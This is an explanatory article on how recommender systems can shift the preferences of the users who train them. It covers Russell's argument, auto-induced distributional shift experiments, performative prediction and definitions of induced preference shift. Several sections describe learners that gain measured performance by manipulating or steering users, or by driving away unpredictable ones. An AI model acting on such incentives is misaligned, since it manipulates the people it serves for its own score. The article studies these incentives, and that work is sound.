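# Recommender systems that change the preferences of the users who train them

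## How a recommender learns from the people it recommends to

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a person from a catalogue too large to look through. YouTube uses one for videos, Netflix for films and Spotify for playlists, and social networks use them to choose the posts in a feed. Most of these systems learn from what people click, watch, skip or like. They record this behaviour and fit a statistical model to it, which determines what to show next.

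The people who receive the recommendations also supply the training data. If the recommendations change what those people like, the next version of the model learns from tastes that the previous version helped to form. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have asked how much this happens, whether a system can raise its measured performance by changing its users, and what designers could do about it. The answers depend on how engineers build and train a recommender.

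### One pass round the loop

Ruth, an invented user, opens a video app on a Monday evening. The app has millions of videos but can show only three on her screen. Large recommenders usually choose in two stages. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes YouTube's version, in which a candidate generator cuts a catalogue on the order of a hundred million videos down to hundreds, and a second model, the ranker, scores those. The highest-scoring videos form the slate, the short list that the user sees. Ruth's slate on Monday holds a bread-baking lesson, some football highlights and a clip of an argument at a town council meeting.

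Ruth watches the council clip for six minutes. The app logs the slate, her choice and her viewing time, and overnight the model trains again on the new log. It now predicts a stronger response to council clips from Ruth and from people whose histories resemble hers, because few users produce enough data for it to learn from each one alone. On Tuesday her slate has the bread lesson and two clips about local politics. Logging, training and serving repeat for as long as the app runs.

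The system's recommender policy is the rule it uses to choose what to show Ruth, given what she has seen and chosen so far. Engagement is the observable behaviour that the system learns to predict or increase, such as clicks or viewing time. Companies measure engagement differently and often combine several measures. For example, YouTube's ranker in 2019 used predicted clicks, expected engagement with the video and other factors.

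Suppose now that Ruth has no particular taste for politics and picks at random from whatever she sees. On Monday one item in three was political, so she had a 33% chance of clicking on politics. On Tuesday the chance is 67%. If she does click on politics, and Wednesday's slate is all political, the chance rises to 100%. She becomes more likely to click on politics each day even though her preferences have not changed.

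A click log reflects a mix of changes in what the system shows, what people click and what they want, but it directly records only the first two. Inferring what people want requires a choice model, an assumed rule linking a user's unobserved preferences to the item the user picks.

Users with different interests can click on the same articles. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes two hypothetical students, Alice and Bob, who each click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system has the same information about both, but Alice is more likely than Bob to engage if the next article is about federal politics.

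Engineers can correct for part of the confusion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items, in which item 1 yields a reward of 1 and item 10 a reward of 10. The old policy, whose choices fill the log, showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner trained on this log without correction ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward times how often the old policy showed it, so it chooses the two middling items, 5 and 6, about 14% of the time each and the best one under 5% of the time. Off-policy correction reweights each logged reward by how likely the new policy is to choose the item compared with the old one, and with it the learner finds item 10. The correction accounts for which items the old policy showed, but it doesn't show whether seeing them changed anyone's taste.

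### Myopic and long-horizon optimization

Ruth's app has so far optimized only her next response, which makes it a myopic system. A long-horizon system optimizes the sum of responses over many steps, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

Research on preference change often uses a few terms from reinforcement learning. The state is the information the system has when it chooses a slate, such as Ruth's past slates and clicks, and perhaps her age and the time of day. The action is the slate. The reward is a number that scores the result, normally by measuring engagement in the case of recommenders. For example, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) worked with music and gave one point for a like plus a tenth of the fraction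 of the track that the listener played. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The next state depends on how Ruth reacts to the slate.

The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The system tries to maximize the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ for the next, and so on. With γ = 0 only the first term survives and the system is myopic. With γ = 0.9, the value Matveev and colleagues used, a like that comes ten tracks later still counts for about a third of a like now.

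The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted sum if the system takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning estimates the Q-values of the best policy by trial. After each step it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, α a small step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The estimate moves a little way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next move. Value that arises late in a sequence works its way back, over many updates, to the early actions that led to it.

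Suppose the app can show Ruth one of two videos. She would watch the council clip for six minutes today, and it would lead to two minutes of viewing tomorrow. She would watch the first episode of a series on municipal corruption for four minutes today, and it would lead to eight minutes tomorrow. A myopic system counts only today's viewing, so it shows the clip. With γ = 0.9, the clip is worth 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.8 minutes and the episode 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 11.2, so a long-horizon system shows the episode.

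Ruth might return tomorrow because the episode introduced her to a series that already suited her taste, or because the episode changed her taste. The eight minutes enter the Q-value the same way in either case.

### Russell's statement of the problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm that maximizes clicks can do better by changing what a person likes than by only learning it, because it can nearly always find something that a user with predictable tastes will click on. He thought that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this sense, and he wrote that the process was already under way and doing grave damage to democratic politics. In a *Wired* article that August, Russell, Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg called for a regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. The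 regulator would organize trials of such algorithms before companies released them to billions of people, according to *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre.

The argument holds only if four conditions are all met. The system must be rewarded for later clicks as well as the next one. Recommendations must be able to change what people want, and some wants must be easier to satisfy than others. The learning algorithm must also learn this from noisy data, even though the far simpler strategy of matching people's existing tastes gets clicks immediately.

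Russell's book left the first condition, a long-term objective, implicit. The objective he named there, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented, is myopic as worded, and a system that maximizes only the next click gains nothing from a more predictable user next month. His later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes the condition explicit, saying that content-selection algorithms learn to manipulate people "in pursuit of their long-term objective". Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that myopic systems can still change people's tastes without any incentive to do so. A change in a learner's data caused by its own outputs is called auto-induced distributional shift. But at least in Russell's version, the claim that a system gains from changing its users depends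 on how far ahead the system optimizes.

The last condition is the least certain. Changing a person's preferences takes many steps, and the effect on clicks may be small compared with ordinary day-to-day variation. Even if a sufficiently capable long-horizon learner would find the strategy, the recommenders of 2019 may not have found it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) suggests more generally that a machine that serves human preferences might gradually mold them into ones that are easier to satisfy, as culture and propaganda already do for the benefit of existing powers.

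*Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) made a related argument about social networks two years before Russell's book. It described the "curator algorithm" that fills a feed as a reinforcement learner whose state includes a partial estimate of the user's mental condition, and argued that the algorithm could learn to manipulate people without the operator intending it. It illustrated its worst category of manipulation with a bar owner who gives away salted snacks, an indirect method whose purpose the customer does not see. A curator algorithm that sells energy drinks might similarly learn to show content that keeps a student awake.

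Albanie and colleagues thought the technology of 2017 was sufficient for this, but they argued from analogies and ran no experiment. A program trained on an Atari boxing game had learned to win by trapping its opponent in a corner, which its makers had not foreseen. During the 2016 US election, companies seeking advertising revenue had found by trial and error that targeted fake news stories drew clicks very effectively. Because people found that strategy, the second example is good evidence that the strategy exists but weaker evidence that an algorithm would find it. The paper is also more about behaviour and profit than about what people want. The idea that a system gains by making its users predictable comes from Russell.

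### Which companies have reported long-horizon training

Companies have published some evidence on whether real recommenders get credit for later clicks. In 2019, Ie and colleagues at Google and YouTube said that practical recommenders largely predicted the user's immediate response. Early attempts at reinforcement learning had involved hundreds of items and a few thousand users.

In 2018, YouTube's engineers described a production recommender that chose among millions of videos. They trained it with REINFORCE, a method that adjusts the policy directly instead of learning Q-values. The off-policy correction in the ten-item simulation comes from that work, and the engineers also tested it on live traffic. Ie and colleagues remarked that this approach, unlike their own, did not explicitly compute gains in long-term value. On the YouTube homepage, they replaced one component of the ranker's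 score, the predicted immediate engagement, with an estimate of cumulative engagement over N days. They kept the network's structure and input features the same to allow a fair comparison with the existing myopic ranker. They gave rewards less weight as the time between visits increased. They trained the new estimate with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of the policy already in use, and reported significant improvements in engagement over the myopic system.

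Before the live test, Ie and colleagues ran a simulation in which each document a user consumed shifted her interest in its topic a little, more often up than down. Good documents also used up less of the time she had for the session. Random recommendations produced an average return of 159.2 per session, a myopic policy 166.3 and the best long-horizon policy 174.6. They attributed the gain to the long-horizon policies choosing better documents, which made sessions longer. They also described it as a legitimate trade-off to give up some engagement now in order to nudge a user towards topics with better material. This is close to the mechanism Russell feared, but its result was benign because the designers of the simulation had made quality prolong engagement, which may not be true on a real platform.

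In 2018, Facebook's engineers described several uses of reinforcement learning, including a deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates Q-values) for managing notifications. This implies some planning ahead, but managing notifications is a narrower task than filling a feed, and it is unclear whether a myopic method would have worked as well. Later writers on preference change took such reports as signs of a wider shift. Carroll and colleagues called optimizing for long-term engagement a growing trend, and Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that major platforms such as Facebook had begun to integrate recommenders based on reinforcement learning.

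Matveev and colleagues, most of them at AI VK in Moscow, gave a more recent and less sweeping account from industry in 2026. They wrote that recommenders typically still optimize immediate feedback, and that reinforcement learning is hard to adopt because feedback is sparse, it is unclear how to design the reward, the infrastructure is demanding, and offline tests have limits. They judged that the reinforcement learning in two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, aligns the recommender with a reward model, that is, with the ranker's scores, and does not optimize long-term reward. They were assessing other companies' systems from outside, but if they are right, describing a product as using reinforcement learning does not establish that it optimizes for the long term.

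Their own system does look ahead, over a listening session. They trained it on Yambda-5B, a public music-listening dataset, and estimated that it would earn more reward per session than models trained to predict the next item. One version also simulates the listener's future responses when it makes a recommendation, and picks the track with the highest predicted long-term return. All of these results are offline estimates, made without playing the recommendations to any listener, and the estimated gains from looking ahead come from the same kind of user model that does the simulating.

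These papers do not establish which objective any particular feed uses today. A successful live test in 2019 does not show whether YouTube kept using the tested model or what it uses now. To apply Russell's argument to a given platform, an outsider would need to know its reward, its discount factor and the length of the sequences it trains on. The outsider would still have to measure the effect on users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how far recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

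## Learners that change their own data (auto-induced distributional shift)

A recommender can change its users without improving its own performance, or its training can come to favour changes in users that do improve it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave auto-induced distributional shift its name and used small experiments to separate the two cases.

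Distributional shift is any change over time in the data that a learner receives, and it is auto-induced only if the learner's own outputs cause it. A crash-prediction program trained on summer driving will predict poorly when it first receives data from snowy roads, but this shift is not auto-induced because the program's predictions did not cause the snow.

Most theory of supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples, assumes that the examples come independently from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, a recommender can become more accurate only by predicting better, but on a live platform it can also do so because its users have become easier to predict.

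If x is what the recommender knows about a user and y is what the user clicks, covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of people who use the service. A news site that promotes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. Its click predictions then improve, although no reader has changed her mind. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), what a given kind of user clicks. Krueger and colleagues give the illusory truth effect as an example. People who have seen a fake news story once find it more credible afterwards, and are presumably more interested in similar stories.

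Concept shift is closer to a change in what someone wants, but it still describes only their clicks. Ruth became more likely to click on politics only because her slate contained more of it, and that counts as concept shift unless x also records the slate.

The definition covers desirable shifts as well as harmful ones. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. The driver brakes and avoids the crash, so the system's data contain fewer crashes than they would have without the warning. The system is meant to cause this shift, which is acceptable because it serves the designers' goal of fewer collisions. A news recommender that changes its readers does not serve the goal of predicting the interests they already have. The choice of score also matters, because if the designers scored the warning system by how often the predicted crashes occurred,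 it would do better when drivers ignored it.

### When a learner acts on an incentive

Krueger and colleagues classify incentives by how a learner responds to them. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's measured performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if the learner would not. It is pursued if the learner actually shows the behaviour.

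If some users are harder to predict than others, a recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive them away. Training only on the next click may keep that incentive hidden, because the error on that click is the same whether or not the user returns. A different training method could reveal the incentive, but the recommender might still not act on it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away, or because ordinary improvements in accuracy raise its score more.

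If a recommender does not change its users' preferences, its training may have hidden the incentive to do so, or it may not yet have learned to act on that incentive. More data or a larger model would change its behavior only in the second case. To distinguish these cases, Krueger and colleagues designed environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed. They called these environments unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

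The training method they mainly worried about was meta-learning, which uses one learning process to tune another. The inner loop is an ordinary learner that updates itself at every step. The outer loop compares how well different inner learners have done and adjusts them. In population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, many learners train side by side. After each interval of T steps the outer loop

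1. scores every learner,
2. overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and
3. makes small random changes to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

The outer loop copies a learner's parameters as well as its settings, so the learner's behaviour spreads too. For example, two recommenders might predict equally well, but one might happen to show articles early in the interval that drive away the users who were hardest to predict. Its remaining users would be easier to predict when it is scored, so it would score higher and the outer loop would copy it. This can happen even though each recommender adjusts itself only to the latest click and the performance measure is unchanged.

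### The two unit tests

One test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. Here a single agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
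| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives the agent half a point more than cooperating at the current step, whatever its previous move was, but lowers its next reward by a full point. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 a step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. With a discount factor γ, cooperating gives up 1/2 now for a discounted gain of γ at the next step, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which should make the agent defect every time. Cooperating counts as failure in this test because the agent gives up immediate reward for a better situation later, as a recommender would by changing a user's tastes.

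In the other test, the learner predicts two numbers at each step and is penalized by the squared error on each. Both numbers average zero, and the second always has variance 1. The first normally has variance σ², but it is zero if the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5. The best prediction at any single step is zero for both.

Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number raises its expected squared error from 1 to about 1.25, but at the next step the error on the first number falls from σ² to 0. In the long run, the accurate predictor's loss is 1 + σ² per step and the inaccurate predictor's is about 1.25, so the inaccurate one does better when σ² is greater than 0.25.

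Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to fit a predictor, does not push a learner toward this behavior. It changes each prediction to reduce the error just measured, and that error does not reflect how the current prediction affects the variance at the next step. Population-based training, however, scored each learner by its loss on the last step of an interval. A learner that had been predicting just over 0.5 reached that step with the variance already gone.

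The ordinary learners almost always passed both tests, but learners under population-based training often failed. Failures were more common with large populations, which are more likely to contain an outlier that does well by investing, and with short intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

The agents in the game failed even when T was 1 and the outer loop scored a single step. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over a second agent. On the next step the second agent earns 1/2, because its own previous move was to cooperate, while the original defector earns −1/2. They describe this as a repeating cycle, but by their own reward table defection does even worse. One step later both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop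 begins to copy cooperators over defectors. An agent profits from defecting only on the step when it switches, and over time an agent's present move usually matches its previous one.

Two further experiments separated this correlation from the effect of a longer horizon. In one, REINFORCE replaced population-based training as the outer loop and maximized the sum of the last T rewards. The agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer horizon was responsible.

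The other used Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. If the agent's previous move were cooperation half the time and defection half the time, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −1/2. But a Q-learner mostly repeats the move it currently rates higher, so its estimates come mainly from steps where it repeated its previous move. On those steps, defecting earns −1/2 and cooperating earns 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

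This Q-learning result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs that included those five, ten ended in cooperation, and all ten depended on a special start. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and fixed the initial state as if it had just cooperated. Without an arrangement of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, but there is no proof that they would last forever.

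Population-based training gives much stronger evidence, and it widens Russell's condition that the system be rewarded for later clicks. The learners in these tests got no such reward from their own objective. It was enough that an outside process selected among them by their later performance. An engineer who sets γ to zero makes the inner loop myopic, but the system as a whole, including the procedure for selecting models, may still have a long horizon.

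### A toy news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has a set of interests and a level of loyalty, which determines how often users of that type visit. When a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which article she will click and chooses one for the top position. She then clicks according to her type's interests.

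The simulation updates the user's type in two ways. The type's loyalty changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article, which produces covariate shift. Its interest in that article's topic rises by 0.003, and the simulation rescales the type's interests to keep their overall size constant, which produces concept shift. Interest in whatever the recommender puts on top therefore always rises, however the network was trained. Krueger and colleagues emphasize that they built this drift into the environment, so the experiment can test whether a change of training method makes the drift larger, but not whether recommendations change real readers.

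The experiment compared 20 trials of population-based training, each with 20 recommenders and an outer-loop interval of ten steps, with 20 trials that used the same random seeds but no outer loop. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically collapsed to a single type of user.

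Some of this could reflect faster learning, since a recommender that predicts better might shift its users more for that reason alone. Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy addresses much of this concern. Below 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with population-based training caused less shift than those trained without it, and above 60% they caused more. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners respond to the incentive. If that holds outside the simulation, tests on a weak model could give false reassurance about a stronger one.

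The pattern depended on the settings, appearing when user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests. A remedy that rotates learners among copies of the environment worked well in the unit tests but failed here.

### Stable and optimal predictions

In the same year another group arrived at the problem from statistics. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Their framework describes a model by its parameters θ and writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once the model is in use. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it gives rise to:

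PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss and z is a single example, such as a user and her click. The framework has two notions of a good model.

- A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θₛ), the data that θₛ itself produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model θₒ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce.

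Their example of a biased coin, adapted here to clicks, shows the difference. Suppose politics fans click on a political article with probability 1/2 + μ + εθ, and everyone else with probability 1/2 − μ − εθ. The recommender predicts 1/2 + θ for the fans and 1/2 − θ for the rest, and its loss is the squared error. Here μ represents the real difference between the groups, and ε is how strongly predictions affect behaviour, for instance because the app displays an article more prominently when a click is predicted.

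If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, fans click 70% of the time when θ = 0. Each retraining sets θ to 0.2 plus 0.2 times its old value, so θ rises to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and eventually settles at 0.25, where the model correctly predicts that fans will click 75% of the time. In general, the stable value is μ/(1 − ε).

The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), here 1/3. A model with this value predicts that fans will click 83.3% of the time, when they actually click 76.7% of the time. Its expected squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.1833 against 0.1875. The exaggerated prediction pushes the fans a little further towards always clicking and everyone else towards never clicking. This makes their behaviour less uncertain, which reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds to it.

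Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, split the performative risk into two parts that make the trade visible. If φ is the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

where Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of θ on data from D. Lowering the first term is ordinary learning: the new model fits people as they currently behave. The bracket measures steering, the gain from moving people to behaviour that suits the new model. Going from the stable to the optimal model in the click example raises the first term by 0.0069 and brings in a steering term of −0.0111.

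This is a small-scale version of Russell's claim that a system can gain by making people more predictable, but it involves no sequence of rewards or discount factor. The prediction test has the same structure. Its stable answer is zero for both numbers, but if σ² is above 0.25, a learner does better in the long run by predicting just over 0.5 for the second number.

The stable model in the click example has also changed people's behaviour, since the fans went from 70% to 75%. That change is auto-induced distributional shift, but the training did not select for it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call echo chambers an apt metaphor for stable points, because the data a stable model collects never provide evidence against it.

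Which of the two points a company approaches depends on how it chooses its models. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) distinguish training on past data, which can learn but not steer, from choosing models by randomized experiments such as A/B tests, which compare versions on live users. The results of these experiments include each version's effect on the people who received it, so they can reward steering. The experiments select models much as the outer loop does in population-based training, but without meta-learning software. A short test would capture only quick changes in users, though, and the size of the effect on any real platform has to be measured.

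Hardt and colleagues also define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in its users' data. They prove that when this power is low, steering users can be only slightly better for the firm than training on past data. They present a simple model in which this power is greatest for a monopoly that personalizes its decisions and can fall to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes.

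### Where retraining leads

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and curved enough and people respond weakly enough to the model. They also proved that the stable and optimal points are close together when the response is weak. Neither guarantee applies when the response is strong. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so repeated retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

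Much of this literature treats the optimal point as the goal and the stable point as a substitute that is easier to find. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, says that whoever deploys a model usually wants to minimize the performative risk ultimately, but that stability is easier to certify and takes only retraining. The people affected by the model may prefer the stable point, because part of the optimal model's advantage can come from steering them.

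Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, argue for stability on grounds of honesty. They study an expert, human or machine, who gives probabilities and receives a score that would reward accurate reports if the predictions did not affect the outcome. When predictions do affect the outcome, the report with the highest expected score is almost never accurate, under fairly mild assumptions. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated worlds, the distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown for yes-or-no questions that such scores can reward an expert for manipulating the world.

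Retraining and gradient descent avoid this, according to Oesterheld and colleagues, because they hold the outcome fixed while they adjust the prediction. Under suitable conditions they arrive at predictions that come true, but there may be several such predictions. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be correct. By their formula, retraining that starts from a forecast of 50% ends at 10%, and retraining that starts from 70% ends at 90%. Both final forecasts are correct, but the bank's customers face a much higher chance of a run in the second case. A recommender that only retrains might likewise lead its users into one of several sets of habits, depending on how it started.

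A stable point can be bad for the company too. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable point converge on the model with the highest performative risk. A stable point may also be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once people's response passes the threshold for Perdomo's guarantee, computing a stable point is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

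The result most relevant to recommenders avoids this difficulty by choosing among several models instead of looking for a single one. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) consider a learner that deploys a sequence of models and has no regret, meaning that its average loss ends up almost no higher than that of the best fixed model on the same data. They prove that choosing at random among the deployed models is then stable on average, however strongly people respond to them. Gradient descent has no regret if the loss is convex, but the loss of a neural network generally isn't. A version of the theorem also covers people whose behaviour depends on every model deployed so far, and the paper uses music playlists as the example.

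According to Farina and Perdomo, this explains why common training methods do not produce runaway feedback loops, in which the learner always has a reason to change its model again. Their theorem for the music case holds however listeners respond, and it sets no limit on how far a listener's taste can move while the models keep up with it.

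## What counts as changing what a user wants (induced preference shift)

Measuring how far a recommender moves its users' tastes requires a definition of taste that is separate from clicking. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at a given moment as a list of numbers, the vector u, and each item as another list, the vector x. Each position in the lists stands for a feature of the content. The value the user gets from engaging with an item is the product of the two:

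u·x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

Suppose the features are politics and baking, and Ruth's vector is (0.2, 0.8). A pure baking lesson, (0, 1), is worth 0.8 to her, and a pure politics clip, (1, 0), is worth 0.2. After a month on the app her vector is (0.5, 0.8), so the politics clip is now worth 0.5.

Induced preference shift is the change in a user's preferences that a recommender policy causes. If Ruth's town held an election that month and her weight on politics would have risen to 0.4 anyway, the policy accounts for only the last 0.1 of the increase. The definition therefore compares what she wants under one policy with what she would have wanted under another. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures the distance between her expected preferences under the policy and under a baseline policy, and adds up these distances over time. It leaves the choice of baseline open because the appropriate one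 depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. Carroll and colleagues suggest random recommendations as one option.

### Why clicks need a choice model

Nobody observes u directly. Carroll and colleagues infer it from choices with a conditional logit model, in which the probability that a user picks item x from a slate is

P(x) = s(x) e^(β u·x) / Σ s(y) e^(β u·y)

Here s(x) is the item's share of the slate, the sum runs over everything on the slate, and β sets how closely choices follow value. With β at zero the user picks at random, and with a very large β she nearly always picks the item she values most. If she values everything equally, the exponentials cancel and she picks each kind of item in proportion to its share. So Ruth's clicks on politics could rise from 33% to 100% while her preferences stayed the same.

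The model also shows why clicks alone cannot establish that a preference has changed. Suppose Ruth chooses between a politics clip and a baking lesson, and politics is worth 1 more to her. With β = 1, she picks politics 73% of the time, but some weeks later she picks it 88% of the time. Her preference may have doubled in strength, or she may value both videos as before and have started choosing more carefully, with β = 2. Only the product of β and u enters the formula, so an analyst cannot separate the two explanations without assuming something about β, however many clicks there are.

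Some methods can learn a hidden state and its link to behaviour together, but according to Carroll and colleagues, the standard one works only if the state changes linearly and has a known number of dimensions. They expect neither to be true of people. In their simulations, an incorrect model of how users choose predicted held-out clicks less well than the correct one, so comparing predictions would help an engineer discard bad models. This can't distinguish the two explanations in Ruth's case, because both predict the same clicks.

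### Changes that resemble a shift in preference

After watching ten council clips, Ruth may skip the eleventh but still enjoy one next week. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) models this boredom as a level of satiation for each kind of item, separate from taste. In its model, the best policy cycles through the items if they are all equally rewarding and tire the user in the same way. Carroll's definition doesn't exclude boredom, because u is whatever explains the user's choice at that moment. To distinguish boredom from a change in taste, an analyst has to model satiation or measure preferences again after a rest.

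Habit is harder to separate from preference. If Ruth always taps the top video, her taps will count as evidence that she likes whatever the app puts there, unless the choice model has a term for position that attributes them to habit. But some habits seem to change what people like. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) gives separate formulas for three effects from psychology: mere exposure (familiar things become more appealing), operant conditioning (rewarded behaviour becomes more likely) and hedonic adaptation (people get used to good and bad experiences). All three change the preference vector in that framework, so they count as preference shifts there.

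People also learn what they already like. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a consumer has tastes but doesn't know them, and updates her beliefs about them after each experience. Whether those beliefs become accurate depends on the mix of experiences she gets. If every politics clip Ruth sees is also funny, she can't tell whether she enjoys the politics or the jokes, and more clips like these won't help. As a consumer learns her tastes, her choices may change a good deal even though the tastes stay fixed.

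Finally, the system may have learned more about a taste that has not changed. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in which improved recommendations raised engagement mainly by replacing the most popular titles with moderately popular ones that suited people better. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a platform where engagement stayed higher after a temporary campaign ended. The evidence suggested that this happened because the recommender had learned from people's behavior during the campaign, not because the campaign had lastingly persuaded them.

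The system's estimates of its users' preferences can also become less accurate. In a toy example from *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a movie recommender trained on ratings of its own recommendations wrongly infers that two users have the same preferences and starts showing them the same films. Someone who saw only their viewing histories might conclude that their tastes had converged.

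### Three hard cases

Suppose a user who had never seen a chess video now watches one every evening. Her u has changed if the weight she puts on puzzles and contests grew as she watched. If that weight was already high, the first chess video was worth a lot to her before she saw it, and her u is the same. Her clicks may look identical in both cases. The logit model assumes that she knows what each item on the slate is worth to her, so when she doesn't, learning about chess shows up in the estimate as a new preference. How much she enjoyed the first video would be better evidence, if the app could measure it. The definition doesn't imply that anything bad happened in either case.

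A second user comes to believe a conspiracy theory. His view of the facts has changed, which in Carroll's framework is part of a wider internal state that includes u. Under the definition, this is a preference shift only if it alters which videos he values. If he now seeks out conspiracy videos, his preferences have shifted because of a false belief. If he keeps watching cookery and football as before but refuses a vaccine, his u may be the same, and a measure of preference shift would miss the recommender's most important effect on him.

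A third user watches short clips until two in the morning and regrets it the next day. If she has done this since her first day on the app, her preferences haven't shifted, and the recommender is responding to an urge she already had. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their u describes momentary behaviour and is poorly suited to long-term preferences. It doesn't include her wish to be someone who goes to bed at eleven.

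So an induced preference shift is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm.

### Drift without an incentive

A recommender can cause a large shift without gaining from it by design. Suppose a user has a 0.50 chance of clicking on videos about one topic and a 0.49 chance for another. The system knows both chances and always shows the likelier topic, and each showing closes 1% of the gap between the current chance and certainty. After n showings the chance for the first topic is

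1 − 0.50 × 0.99ⁿ

which is about 0.70 after 50 showings. The second topic never appears and stays at 0.49. A difference of one percentage point has grown to 21.

The rule counts only the next click, so its discount factor is zero. If the two starting chances had been swapped, perhaps because of something the user watched the week before, she would have ended up with the opposite tastes. If the system had alternated between the topics, both chances would have risen, to about 0.61 and 0.60.

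A system that planned for all 50 clicks would also show the first topic every time, because in this example no other sequence gives a higher chance of a click at any step. An outsider who saw only the sequence of videos could not tell whether the system was optimizing for the long term. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, however, a myopic recommender moved users much less than one trained by reinforcement learning, though in the same direction.

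### Theories of self-reinforcing taste

The example depends on the assumption that seeing a topic makes a person like it more. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied what follows from assumptions of this kind in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They call a user's interests weakly degenerate if they stray arbitrarily far from where they started, and strongly degenerate if they also never come back.

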